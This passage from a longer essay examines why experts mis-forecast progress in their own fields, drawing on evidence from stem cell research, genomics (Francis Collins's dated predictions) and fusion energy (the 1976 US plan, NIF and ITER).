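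The survey also included 58 trainees. Established researchers were less hopeful than the trainees that the replications would find significant effects, and so had better Brier scores (0.43 against 0.51). If optimism depended only on who enters the profession, the two groups should have been about equally hopeful. Watching experiments fail for some years probably makes people more cautious in general, even if they remain partial to their own topic.

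Selection also continues after people join a field, because those who are disappointed leave. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into human patients. According to one exchange in the interviews, after the field's early setbacks "lots of people got very depressed and left the whole thing". A later survey of the field would have missed most of them, so the setbacks could have raised the average forecast.

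### What an early date can earn

Competition for funding can favor optimistic forecasts even when every applicant is honest. Suppose ten laboratories apply for the same grant to do work that would take any of them ten years, and their honest estimates vary around ten years with a standard deviation of two. The shortest of the ten estimates will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, or 6.9 years. A funder who always picks the shortest estimate will therefore keep funding ten-year projects that were honestly forecast to take about seven.

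Laboratories can presumably see which grant bids win, and some will shorten their estimates to match. A date that sounds close can also attract investors, press coverage and staff. Amodei's forecast for interpretability, for instance, came in an essay that also urged more researchers to work on it. A later date would have weakened that appeal, but this doesn't make the forecast insincere, since someone who expected success soon would have good reason to recruit.

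Stem cell research has the best-documented record of early predicted dates for treatments in the press. Kamenova and Caulfield (2015) studied how 14 British, American and Canadian newspapers covered the field from 2010 to 2013. According to EuroStemCell's *Ethics to Hype*, a summary that Caulfield reviewed, 212 of the 307 articles, or 69%, suggested that treatments would arrive within five to ten years or sooner. (An account in The Hospitalist gives the 69% as a share of only those stories that mentioned a timeline.) Scientists had supplied the information or quotes behind the timeline in 64% of the 212 articles.

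Kamenova told The Hospitalist that a new drug takes 12 years on average to get from the laboratory to the market, and that few drugs that enter preclinical testing reach human trials. A scientist who expected a treatment in five to ten years was expecting it to arrive faster than the average successful drug. The last of those ten-year forecasts reached its deadline in 2023. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* noted in 2025 that few stem cell therapies had entered routine clinical use.

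The newspaper study shows that scientists were the source of many early dates, but not why they gave them. They may have planned badly, or they may have joined the field because they were hopeful. Reporters may also have called the most quotable people. After the company Geron abandoned its pioneering programme to treat spinal cord injuries, newspapers began to move from "10 years or less" to "distant future", although the tone of the articles stayed positive. If rewards alone had set the dates, a setback probably would not have changed them.

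Comparing the same people's forecasts before and after the money came in would help isolate the effect of incentives. California offers something close to that. In 2004, the state's voters approved campaigners' request to put US$3 billion into stem cell research. BioEdge's *Reality check for California stem cell initiative* reported that officials of the agency that hands out the money later sounded much less upbeat than the campaign had, and that the latest estimate for cures had become 25 years. The agency's new president, Alan Trounson, said that medical science had produced very few substantial developments in less time than that, which had been just as true in 2004. Still, the campaigners and the later officials were not all the same people, and some of them may have learned something in between.

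Forecasts can become too optimistic even if few of the scientists involved lied. Caulfield told KQED that every step in spreading scientific news involves incentives to make progress sound rosier than it is, but that in most cases "these pressures are largely unconscious". He also described to Motherboard a "hype pipeline" that starts with researchers under career pressure and continues through press offices and newsrooms, which add more spin. If he is right, the date a newspaper gives for success can be much earlier than the one the scientist would give in private, even if each person along the way changed it only slightly.

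Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. Buehler's students named too early a date for finishing an hour's exercise when they had nothing to gain by doing so. The trial investigators were far too hopeful about timing in an unpaid survey. It is unclear how much incentives add to this optimism, and the amount likely varies a lot, since a company head raising money has more to gain from an early date than a professor with a permanent post.

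Forecasting an early date may also help make it come true. If the forecast of a kidney by 2034 doubles funding, the kidney may come sooner. But the people who make a forecast are often not the ones who suffer if it is wrong. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can gain immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and governments usually bear the losses when a promise fails years later.

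### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the history of nuclear missile guidance, argues in *The Certainty Trough* that people at a middle distance from a technology are more certain about it than those closest to it. The people who do the experiments and tests are highly uncertain because they have seen how many things can go wrong. Uncertainty is lower among people who use the results and are committed to the technology, but know the tests only from reports. It is high again among outsiders who oppose the technology or back a rival to it. The certainty trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from where the knowledge is made.

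The people who produce the knowledge are less sure of it than its committed users, which seems to conflict with insiders' promises of treatments in five years. Brown and Michael explain this by noting that a scientist can be both producer and user. As a producer, she knows what went wrong at the bench last week, but when she looks for investment she is using her own results and speaks with a user's confidence. They don't think she needs to feel any contradiction.

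Interviews with researchers give some idea of how optimism developed in xenotransplantation. In the early 1990s, new ways of altering animals' genes seemed to offer a way round the human immune system. A leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. One researcher remembered colleagues talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig's heart at the age of fifty. The field had hoped that once it overcame the first, very fast form of rejection, the rest would be like an ordinary transplant, but it then found more immune barriers. Surgeons first transplanted a heart from a gene-edited pig into a living patient in 2022. The interviews rely on memory, and people who know the outcome may recall more or less enthusiasm than there was.

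The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cells, then the new hope, would meet the same obstacles. A biotechnology researcher expected them to run into "the same brick walls" and put the excitement down partly to fundraising, because "the pressure is to hype". A kidney surgeon saw no reason to expect obstacles on the same scale, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and growing human cells was not. Brown and Michael infer that people close to the laboratory work generalise from past disappointments, while those further away see each new technology as a fresh start. The evidence is only suggestive, since they quote only a handful of interviews and the surgeon also had research experience.

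Insiders who are less certain can also still be wrong. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, disputes the assumption that the people who produce knowledge are the best judges of its accuracy. The modellers were sometimes less able to spot flaws in their models than some of the people who used them. Producers and users were also hard to tell apart, because many groups had contributed parts to each model. Similarly, someone who builds one part of a kidney may only be a user of the other parts, and may trust them as much as an investor would.

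"Insider" covers a wide range of people. The head of a laboratory may spend most of her week raising money and reading summaries of other people's experiments. That may put her nearer the bottom of the trough than the student who runs the experiments, so it would be worth asking the student.

### When experts are too pessimistic

Some scientists have instead been too pessimistic about their own fields. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an online essay from 2012, gives a few examples. Wilbur Wright recalled in a speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", but the first nuclear reactor ran in 1942. The mathematician George Polya thought that nobody could ever build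 a machine to draw probabilistic inferences, but AI researchers were working on this by the late 1980s.

These forecasters were insiders, and Wright was building the aircraft himself. According to the essay, he was so close to the problem that he saw every difficulty and no solution, and he mistook not knowing how to solve it for knowing that it was very hard. He should have spread his forecast over a wide range of early and late dates, but he shifted it to a late one.

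On this view, the optimist and the pessimist are both too sure. The essay cites research in which people gave ranges they were 80% confident contained the right answer, but only 30% to 40% of the ranges did. A range that is too narrow is likely to miss whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. The author had also heard scientists agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say in the same conversation that some technology was more than fifty years away. These opinions conflict, because someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive can't rule out the next fifty years.

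A list of experts' overly pessimistic forecasts can't show how often experts underestimate what is coming, because it leaves out all their other forecasts. Suppose someone finds twenty scientists who confidently said that a technology was fifty years away and were proved wrong within ten. Those twenty could come from forty such forecasts, in which case half were badly wrong, or from two thousand, in which case only 1% were and scientists' forecasts deserve a lot of trust.

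A single case like Wright's forecast can settle little. Suppose he meant that there was an even chance of flight by 1951, and that the chance was the same every year. Flight by 1903 would then have had about a 3% chance. If a hundred perfectly calibrated inventors had made the same forecast about a hundred machines, about three of the machines would have worked within two years, and those three forecasts are the ones people would quote.

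The way people compile the lists also determines which kind of error they find. Most start with a technology that exists, such as aircraft or reactors, and look for experts who doubted it. Because these technologies did arrive, any wrong forecast about whether they would was too pessimistic. Starting with technologies that never arrived would turn up only optimistic errors. The Covid-19 vaccine experts' forecasts avoid this problem, but they concern only one event.

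Some of the quotes may not be forecasts. Readers of the essay pointed out that famous remarks about low demand for computers may have been accurate for the computers of 1943. Others objected that the examples were cherry-picked and mentioned the moon landing, which people correctly expected a few years in advance. The author first called the scientists in those conversations overconfident, but withdrew the charge because judging overconfidence requires knowing how people's other predictions turned out.

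Confident pessimism is sometimes justified. We can be very sure that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, and almost as sure that practical travel near the speed of light isn't coming soon, because we understand the size of the problem and the limits of every available engine. The weight a pessimistic forecast deserves depends on whether the forecaster can name an obstacle and explain why it will hold. For example, a biologist who says that no known material can carry blood through vessels as fine as a kidney's has given a reason to expect a late date, but if she says only that she can't imagine how anyone would do it, that is weak evidence.

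Obstacles are hardest to judge when overcoming them requires a new idea. The essay borrows a distinction between problems that need steady work, which people can schedule fairly well, and problems that need an insight, which hardly anyone can schedule. Its example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. One reader suggested testing whether a problem is far off by checking whether much easier problems of the same kind also look far off. The reader noted that the Riemann hypothesis seemed far off by this test, since even a weaker conjecture that follows from it looked out of reach. But the test is based only on existing methods, so it can't account for an idea that nobody has had yet.

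### When a late date is safer

Some pessimism may also come from incentives. A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that scientists say things are a long way off because they are afraid of sounding like mere enthusiasts. Scientists look foolish if they promise something that doesn't come, but they lose little respect if they say it is fifty years away and it arrives sooner. This is a guess with no data behind it, but it fits the way many academics talk. If it is right, the pressure should be strongest where a field has already embarrassed itself, because enthusiasm does the most damage to a scientist's reputation there.

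Buehler and colleagues make the more general point that the best way to predict depends on what each kind of error costs. This can be made exact. Suppose a researcher loses $a$ for every year by which the kidney arrives after the date she gave, and $b$ for every year by which it arrives before. Her expected loss is smallest if she names the date for which

$$P(\text{kidney by that date}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

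because at that point, moving the date by a little in either direction would cost her as much as it saves. If the two errors cost the same, she should name the date by which she thinks the chance is 50%.

Suppose she privately gives the kidney a 20% chance by 2032, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2045. If she is writing a grant application, and a date that is too late hurts her four times as much as one that is too early, she should write 2032. If she is signing a contract with penalties for late delivery, and a date that is too early hurts her four times as much, she should insist on 2045. The same belief produces dates 13 years apart. She may also give different answers to different audiences. Brown and Michael observed that scientists who admit to acute uncertainty in private often make forceful promises in public, so it helps to know who she was talking to before discounting her date.

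## Genomics: what was promised and what arrived

The geneticist Francis Collins has left an unusually long record of dated forecasts about his own field. From 1993 to 2008 he headed the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which helped lead the Human Genome Project, an effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. As the project neared its end, he forecast what it would do for medicine by 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040. The first two dates have passed. Everyday medicine has changed much more slowly than he predicted, while the price of sequencing, or reading DNA, has fallen much faster than he expected.

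### Reading the genome

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, Congress heard that it would cost about $3 billion and end in 2005. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the researchers finished in April 2003 and spent $2.7 billion (both figures are in 1991 dollars). Many scientists had doubted that the project could succeed. Even Collins later wrote, with two colleagues, that in 1990 there had been "very little reason to be confident".

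The project's leaders moved the expected completion date forward twice. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), the Shattuck Lecture to Massachusetts doctors, reported the change from 2005 to 2003. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an article for general readers, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian then expected the sequence to be complete by 2002. That was a few months too early, a small error for a project that took 13 years.

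The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but it had almost 400 gaps that nobody could read with the technology of the time. Researchers did not fill most of them until 2022, so someone who took the 1999 promise of "the complete DNA sequence" literally could say the project was very late. But the gaps seemed to contain few genes, so they probably made little difference to the search for the causes of disease.

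The leaders could forecast this task well because they knew how much there was to read and could measure how fast they were reading it. One of their first milestones, a map of genetic markers, came a year early with at least four times the planned detail. By March 1999, 15% of the sequence was finished or nearly finished. If they fell behind, they could buy more machines, and competition from a private company gave them a reason to hurry.

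The cost of sequencing then fell faster than Collins had expected. NHGRI estimates that repeating the job in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. A good draft of one person's genome cost about $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. The cost was $525 in 2022, according to NHGRI data cited in DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The University of Minnesota's genomics centre, UMGC, now quotes $60 for a genome, although that covers only the chemicals.

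The biotechnology magazine GEN reviewed Collins's forecasts on the 20th anniversary of the first drafts and reported that he had expected the $1,000 genome by 2030. By 2010 he had noticed the trend in costs and was forecasting a cost below $1,000 within three to five years. That forecast was right by the count of the company Illumina, which said it had reached $1,000 in 2014. It was a little early by NHGRI's count, which was still just above $4,000 in mid-2015. The two counts may not cover the same expenses, since NHGRI includes items such as labour and administration and warns that companies differ in what they leave out.

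### John's genetic tests

Collins also told the Massachusetts doctors how they might treat a patient in 2010. John, aged 23, smokes and has high cholesterol. He takes 15 genetic tests, which put his risk of lung cancer at six times the average, of colon cancer at four times and of coronary artery disease at two and a half times. John's doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes and plans yearly colonoscopies from the age of 45. John decides to give up smoking because of the lung cancer result.

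John was partly a teaching device. Collins called the case hypothetical, made up three of the genes, and used it to argue that doctors needed training in genetics and patients needed protection from discrimination. He warned that finding the genes behind common diseases was "a formidable task" and that new treatments would generally take "many more years of intensive research". But preparing doctors for 2010 made little sense unless he thought something like John's visit was likely by then. In 2019 Joyner and Paneth, two critics of the field, treated the lecture as a set of predictions and checked them one by one in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*.

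Collins made his main forecast for 2010 in at least three versions. Collins and McKusick (2001) wrote in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* that genetic prediction of disease and of drug response "will reach the medical mainstream in the next decade or so", and that drugs designed using genomics would follow soon after. In the article for general readers, predictive tests were "likely to be available for many common conditions" by 2010. The slides for his talks forecast tests for "a dozen conditions". This last version was by far the easiest to meet, because laboratories could offer a dozen tests even if few doctors ordered them.

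The table lists his forecasts for 2010 and 2020. Most come from the slides, which he showed again in Collins (2010), *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*. GEN reported the gene therapy forecast.

| Forecast | Due | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Met | Tests were on sale, though many predicted little |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | 2010 | Met | One example is regular colonoscopy for inherited colon cancer |
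| Many primary care doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Doubtful | In GEN's review, doctors were still uncomfortable interpreting results |
| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, its limits debated | 2010 | Met | This is Collins's own verdict |
| US law against genetic discrimination | 2010 | Mostly met | A 2008 law covers health insurance and jobs, but not life insurance |
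| Access to genetic medicine still unequal | 2010 | Met | It was |
| Gene therapy works for a few conditions | 2010 | Late | GEN dates the first two US approvals to 2017 and 2019 |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common illnesses | 2020 | Mostly unmet | Joyner and Paneth found that genetic studies had not filled the drug pipeline |
| Treatment matched to the molecular "fingerprint" of each tumour | 2020 | Partly met | Routine in some cancers, but few patients have a tumour with a clear target |
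| Genetic tests standard before prescribing many drugs | 2020 | Unmet | A specialist told GEN that such testing was "relatively rare" |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Unmet | Psychiatrists still diagnose mainly from symptoms |
| Signs that heritable gene therapy could be safe | 2020 | Unmet | An international commission concluded in 2020 that embryo editing was not ready for use |

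Collins had judged his own forecasts more generously in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), where he reprinted six forecasts for 2010 and said that all had come true "with some caveats". That is defensible for most of the six, but the forecast that access to medicine would remain unequal could come true without any progress in genetics, and the list left out the forecast about gene therapy. He also admitted that many of the tests on sale had limited value, and that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. A few months later he told reporters that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped, according to Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010).

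Most of his forecasts that came true were about what would be available or what the law would be. He did worse at forecasting what ordinary doctors would do, and worse still with his forecasts for 2020, which depended on new drugs for common diseases.

Between 2000 and 2010, his date for the larger change seems to have slipped by five to ten years, though his two forecasts may not describe quite the same event. In 2000, as Joyner and Paneth quote him, he expected "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years (2015 to 2020). In 2010 he said that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years" (2020 to 2030), according to HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10*. Other scientists were less hopeful: Butler's *Human genome at ten* reported that most of the more than 1,000 life scientists polled by the journal Nature did not expect the revolution for decades.

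Collins explained the slow start with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. His own record fits this poorly, because he underestimated how far the cost of sequencing would fall in 15 years. The law is also too convenient, because it lets a forecaster treat a missed deadline as a reason to expect even more later.

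### Many genes with small effects

John's tests were useful because each result changed his estimated risk a lot. For common diseases, geneticists have mostly found variants that barely change it. If 10% of people get a disease and 5% of people carry a variant that multiplies the risk by six, carriers have a 48% chance of getting the disease and everyone else has an 8% chance, so it is well worth knowing who carries the variant. If instead 30% of people carry a variant that multiplies the risk by 1.2, carriers have an 11.3% chance and everyone else has a 9.4% chance, so doctors would have no good reason to treat the two groups differently.

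Combining ten such variants helps less than one might hope. If people inherit them independently and the risks multiply, the average person carries three, and about one person in twenty carries six or more. Someone with exactly six has

$$1.2^{3} \approx 1.7$$

times the risk of someone with three, or about 17% against 10%. Five out of six people who got that alarming result would never get the disease.

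Collins and his co-authors knew the effects would probably be small, but they seem to have badly underestimated how many genes there would be. They wrote that researchers expected "five to ten - and perhaps more" genes to be involved in diabetes. Genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of thousands of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of places, became the main tool for finding them. At first the results matched the forecast, and one of Collins's 2010 slides lists the first nine regions linked to type 2 diabetes. In 2019, Joyner and Paneth wrote that diabetes, high blood pressure and depression were each linked to many hundreds of variants, which even together explained only a small part of the variation in who fell ill.

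Early reports of large effects had also encouraged people. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a 1994 Nature cover story about an "osteoporosis gene". A study of a few hundred people had found that variants in one gene explained 75% of the genetic differences in bone density. The researchers later corrected a laboratory error and reported a weaker effect. A study with about a hundred times as many people found that the gene explained less than 1%.

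At least one expert foresaw the problem. Minnesota Daily's *Genetic tests won't give flawless disease risk predictions* quotes Neil Holtzman, who had chaired a federal task force on genetic testing, on the claim that within 10 to 20 years medicine would predict who would get a particular common disease: "That is not going to happen, with very rare exceptions." Unlike Wilbur Wright, Holtzman could name the obstacle. He thought the technology was adequate but the genetics were too complicated, because many genes and environmental factors have to combine.

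Even an accurate test might not have made John stop smoking. Joyner and Paneth cite a review of 18 studies that found no support for the idea that telling people their genetic risks changes their behaviour. They add that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by at least 20, so John already had a stronger reason to quit than any genetic result could give him. Evans, Meslin and colleagues (2011), in *Deflating the Genomic Bubble*, point out that for every person who learns their risk is above average, another learns that theirs is below. If genetic results were powerful enough to make people at higher risk quit, they might also encourage those at lower risk to keep smoking.

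### From a finding to a treatment

A variant that predicts little can still lead to a good drug. Collins listed the opposite belief as a common misconception in his 2010 slides. Common variants in the gene for the protein that statins block have a small effect on cholesterol, but statins lower it a lot. This is because a drug can block a protein far more thoroughly than a typical variant alters it.

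The difficulty is that many steps lie between a genetic association and a treatment. The variant that an association study identifies may do nothing itself but sit close to one that does. Researchers then have to find the gene responsible, work out what it does in the body, make a drug that changes this safely, and test the drug in people. Animal tests may not help much in choosing which drugs to try in people. Ioannidis describes a review of 1,026 possible stroke treatments in which those that went on to human testing had worked no better in animals than those that did not.

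Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, measured how often such promises come true. They searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, found 101 papers that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number of the 101 |
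|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of the ideas never reached a published randomised trial. Of the 27 that did, 19 had at least one favourable result, so most of the ideas that dropped out did so before the stage at which the trial investigators in the earlier survey made their forecasts. An idea that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to be tested in people later. Ideas moved to human testing about eight times as fast when one of the paper's authors worked in industry, though companies may have joined projects that were already closest to a product.

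About 5% of the findings had led to a treatment within two decades, though with only 101 papers the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. This is a useful base rate for judging a claim that a single laboratory finding will lead to a treatment, but a poor one for a whole field, which can succeed if a few of its findings do. The papers also predate the genome project, which its supporters hoped would speed everything up.

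The genome project did speed up the search for genes. Collins recalled that his laboratory and several others spent years and about $50 million before finding the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989. He thought that by 2010 a good graduate student could do it in a few days. But suppose it takes four years to find a gene and another 16 to turn the discovery into a treatment. Cutting the search to a few days then shortens the total time by only about a fifth. The project's leaders controlled the sequencing but had very little control over the work that followed.

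### The critics and the later successes

Evans, Meslin and colleagues were not against genomics. One of them, Caulfield, later studied newspapers' timelines for stem cell treatments. They blamed the hype on the usual career pressures, companies selling tests directly to the public, and governments that saw research mainly as a source of economic growth. They expected quick progress in diagnosing rare diseases caused by a single gene, useful drug-response tests for a few carefully chosen treatments, and a long wait for most new therapies. Their forecasts have held up better than Collins's, although they had the advantage of making them ten years later.

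Joyner and Paneth were harsher. They found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy or any other measure of public health, and argued that the field's basic assumptions were unsound. They had good evidence about common diseases. For example, trials had shown no benefit from using genetic tests to set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous at the wrong dose. But even a very effective treatment for a rare disease would barely change national life expectancy. About 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease, and giving each of them 30 more years of life would raise the national average by about three days.

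Some of their other judgements were soon out of date. In January 2019 they wrote that the new genetically based drugs for cystic fibrosis had modest effects and huge costs. That October, 30 years after the gene was discovered, the US regulator approved a three-drug combination called Trikafta. It is still extremely expensive, but it greatly improves lung function and suits about 90% of patients.

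Treatment for sickle cell disease is an even better example of both success and delay. Scientists had known the molecular cause since the 1950s. In 2007 and 2008, genome-wide association studies linked variants in a gene called BCL11A to how much fetal haemoglobin adults make. Fetal haemoglobin, the form of the oxygen-carrying protein that babies have before birth, can stand in for the faulty adult form. In December 2023 the US regulator approved Casgevy, for which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them so that BCL11A no longer suppresses fetal haemoglobin, and put them back. Genome-wide studies therefore did help produce a treatment about 15 years later, but GEN noted that Collins's predictions had left out the impact of gene editing. Casgevy also requires chemotherapy and has a US list price of $2.2 million, so even after approval it is far from the routine care he described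 in 1999.

It is hard to say how much credit the genome project deserves for some of the earlier successes. Imatinib, one of the cancer drugs that Collins praised in 2010, succeeded in time for his forecasts, but its success owed little to the finished sequence. Its makers had designed it to block the product of a known genetic fault, and it was already doing very well in patients when he wrote his article for general readers in about 2000.

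Collins's forecasts for 2030 have four years left to run. One was that the average lifespan would reach 90, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*. Life expectancy in the United States was still below 80 in 2024, so this will almost certainly fail. In *Precision Medicine in 2030* (2021), Denny and Collins made a newer forecast, that precision medicine "will continue to transform healthcare in the coming decade". Nobody will be able to show in 2030 that this was wrong, because they didn't say how much transformation would count.

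## Energy research: fusion, solar power and hydrogen

In genomics, insiders underestimated how fast sequencing costs would fall and overestimated how soon sequencing would change medicine. In energy research, the same two errors occurred in different technologies. People working on nuclear fusion have repeatedly named dates that were too early, while experts on wind and solar power expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did. Hydrogen developers have finished very few of their plants on time, even though their industry is growing fast.

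### The 1976 fusion plan

Fusion releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together, as happens in the sun. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It must reach about 100 million degrees and stay dense enough for long enough to release more energy than the heating puts in. The leading design since the 1970s has been the tokamak, which holds the hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

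The US Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the government's energy research, forecast when fusion research would lead to a demonstration power station. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives five forecasts, called Logics, because the date depended on how much money Congress provided.

| Path | Demonstration reactor starts | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
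|---|---|---|
| Logic I, steady research | Possibly never | Not given |
| Logic II, moderate growth | Early 21st century (2005 in the budget) | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV, accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II would have cost more in total than the two faster, more ambitious paths, mostly because the government would have had to run laboratories for longer. The planners treated Logic III as their reference case, but even there the reactor could start in 1995 if tokamak experiments went well or in 2005 if they went poorly.

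Nobody has built the reactor. The planners' defenders can say that the forecast depended on funding that never came, and the budget tables support them. Logic III needed $8.8 billion from 1978 to 1990, and Logic II needed $5.8 billion. Consumer prices roughly doubled over that period, so even Logic II needed between $11 billion and $12 billion in 1990 prices. The United States spent about $11 billion, in the same prices, on its entire fusion programme from the 1950s to 1990. Funding therefore fell short of every path that had a target date.

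The government had also stopped planning for the same goal. ERAB (1986), a board that advised the Department of Energy, noted that the department's fusion plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype power station. By 1990 the official target had moved to about 2020. Meeting it again depended on budgets rising, but Congress cut them in the mid-1990s.

So the planners weren't wrong about 1998, because they said in advance what funding the date required and they didn't get it. But this doesn't show that they would have been right with the money. In 1979 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that fusion was still in basic research and that it was too early to assume that all the problems had been identified. The plan also included a step the government did pay for, a large tokamak at Princeton, which was due to start in mid-1981 but started in December 1982. A delay of a year and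 a half is modest, but it came on the first large machine, and three more had to follow in sequence.

The conditional form suited Congress, which was deciding how much to spend. It was less useful to an electricity company that wanted to know whether to expect fusion power in 1998, because the company also had to guess what Congress would do. Suppose the company gave the reactor a 60% chance with Logic III funding and a 2% chance without it, and thought there was a 10% chance of the funding. Its overall estimate should have been

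$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \approx 0.08$$

or 8%, which is far from what a headline such as "fusion by 1998" would suggest.

To find out how fusion forecasts do when the money arrives, we can look at two projects that governments did pay for.

### Ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. This produces X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium. If they crush it evenly enough, the fuel burns. The usual test of ignition is whether the fusion reactions release more energy than the lasers deliver to the target.

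The National Ignition Facility (NIF) was completed in 2009 instead of 2002, and its cost rose from $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012). NIF then began a campaign to reach ignition by 2012.

The Department of Energy's review of that goal in May 2012 was unusually good because it asked each of ten outside reviewers for the probability of ignition by the end of December. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised their combined view as "highly unlikely". The laser, targets and measuring equipment were working very well. But on the campaign's main measure of progress, which combined the energy released with how tightly the fuel was packed, the best results were only a tenth of what ignition required.

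The forecast failed because computer models had wrongly predicted that the existing capsules would ignite or come close. The real capsules imploded too slowly and mixed with their own fuel. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, Deeney, a government official, explains that the schedule had assumed the models were a good guide, and "we learned that was not the case". The forecast therefore had an unstated condition, but it concerned the science rather than the budget. A forecaster can't use that kind of condition as an excuse, because people wanted the forecast to tell them whether the science would work.

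The reviewers were right about December 2012, but several also hoped for ignition within a few years, and that took until December 2022. On the successful shot, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion reactions released 3.15. These reviewers did not run NIF, though most worked in the same field, and they judged the next seven months much better than the next few years. They had measurements of how far away ignition was in 2012, but nothing comparable for estimating how quickly the remaining problems could be solved.

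NIF's funders later became much less confident. After the miss, the agency responsible said that it was "much, much closer" to the goal, according to slides by Moses (2012). But in 2016, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the agency reported that the question was whether NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration, not when. NIF reached ignition six years later. The agency wasn't wrong, because it had only expressed doubt, not predicted failure, but closing the laboratory because of that doubt would have been premature.

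Achieving ignition is also far from generating electricity. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, about a hundred times the energy the fusion reactions released.

### ITER's moving dates

ITER is a large tokamak that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in France. Its designers want it to produce ten times as much fusion power as they use to heat the fuel. They once expected first plasma, when the machine first contains hot ionised gas, in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists the dates that replaced it.

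| Year of forecast | First operation expected | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

Over the 13 years between the first and last of these forecasts, the expected date of first operation slipped by 15 years, so it was further away at the end than at the beginning.

The slip from 2025 to 2034 makes ITER look somewhat worse than it is, because the two dates refer to different events. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine, which ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called "rather symbolic". In 2034 a more complete machine is due to begin 27 months of research, according to ITER (2024). Milestones that kept the same meaning have slipped less. Running the magnets at full energy moved from 2033 to 2036, and using deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039.

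On that last measure, ITER was 19 years away in 2016 and 15 years away in 2024, so it made four years of progress in eight years. If it continues at that pace, it will first burn the real fuel in about 2054, though this is a crude extrapolation from two points. The new managers say their plan is more cautious and includes more testing of parts before assembly. If so, they may do better than their predecessors.

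Lack of money explains little of the delay. The estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010, and the members continued with the project. In slides on the new schedule, Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, blames late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Barabaschi's predecessors could not have foreseen the pandemic, but they committed the planning fallacy by leaving out ordinary problems they could have expected, such as parts arriving late or cracked.

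ITER's experiments haven't started, so none of its delays so far has come from a failed one. In the years after 2009, NIF had a working machine, but its fusion experiments fell short. A fusion power station would have to overcome both the problems of building the machine and those of the physics.

NIF and ITER weaken the defence of the 1976 plan, because both had a large share of the money they needed and still ran about a decade late. If Congress had fully funded Logic III, the United States would probably have built a demonstration reactor well after 1998, but much sooner than it will with the budgets it chose.

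### Private fusion companies

Private companies now give the earliest dates for fusion power. The best known of these companies, Helion in Washington state, plans to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Helion had earlier expected its Polaris prototype to produce net electricity in 2024, but it did not.

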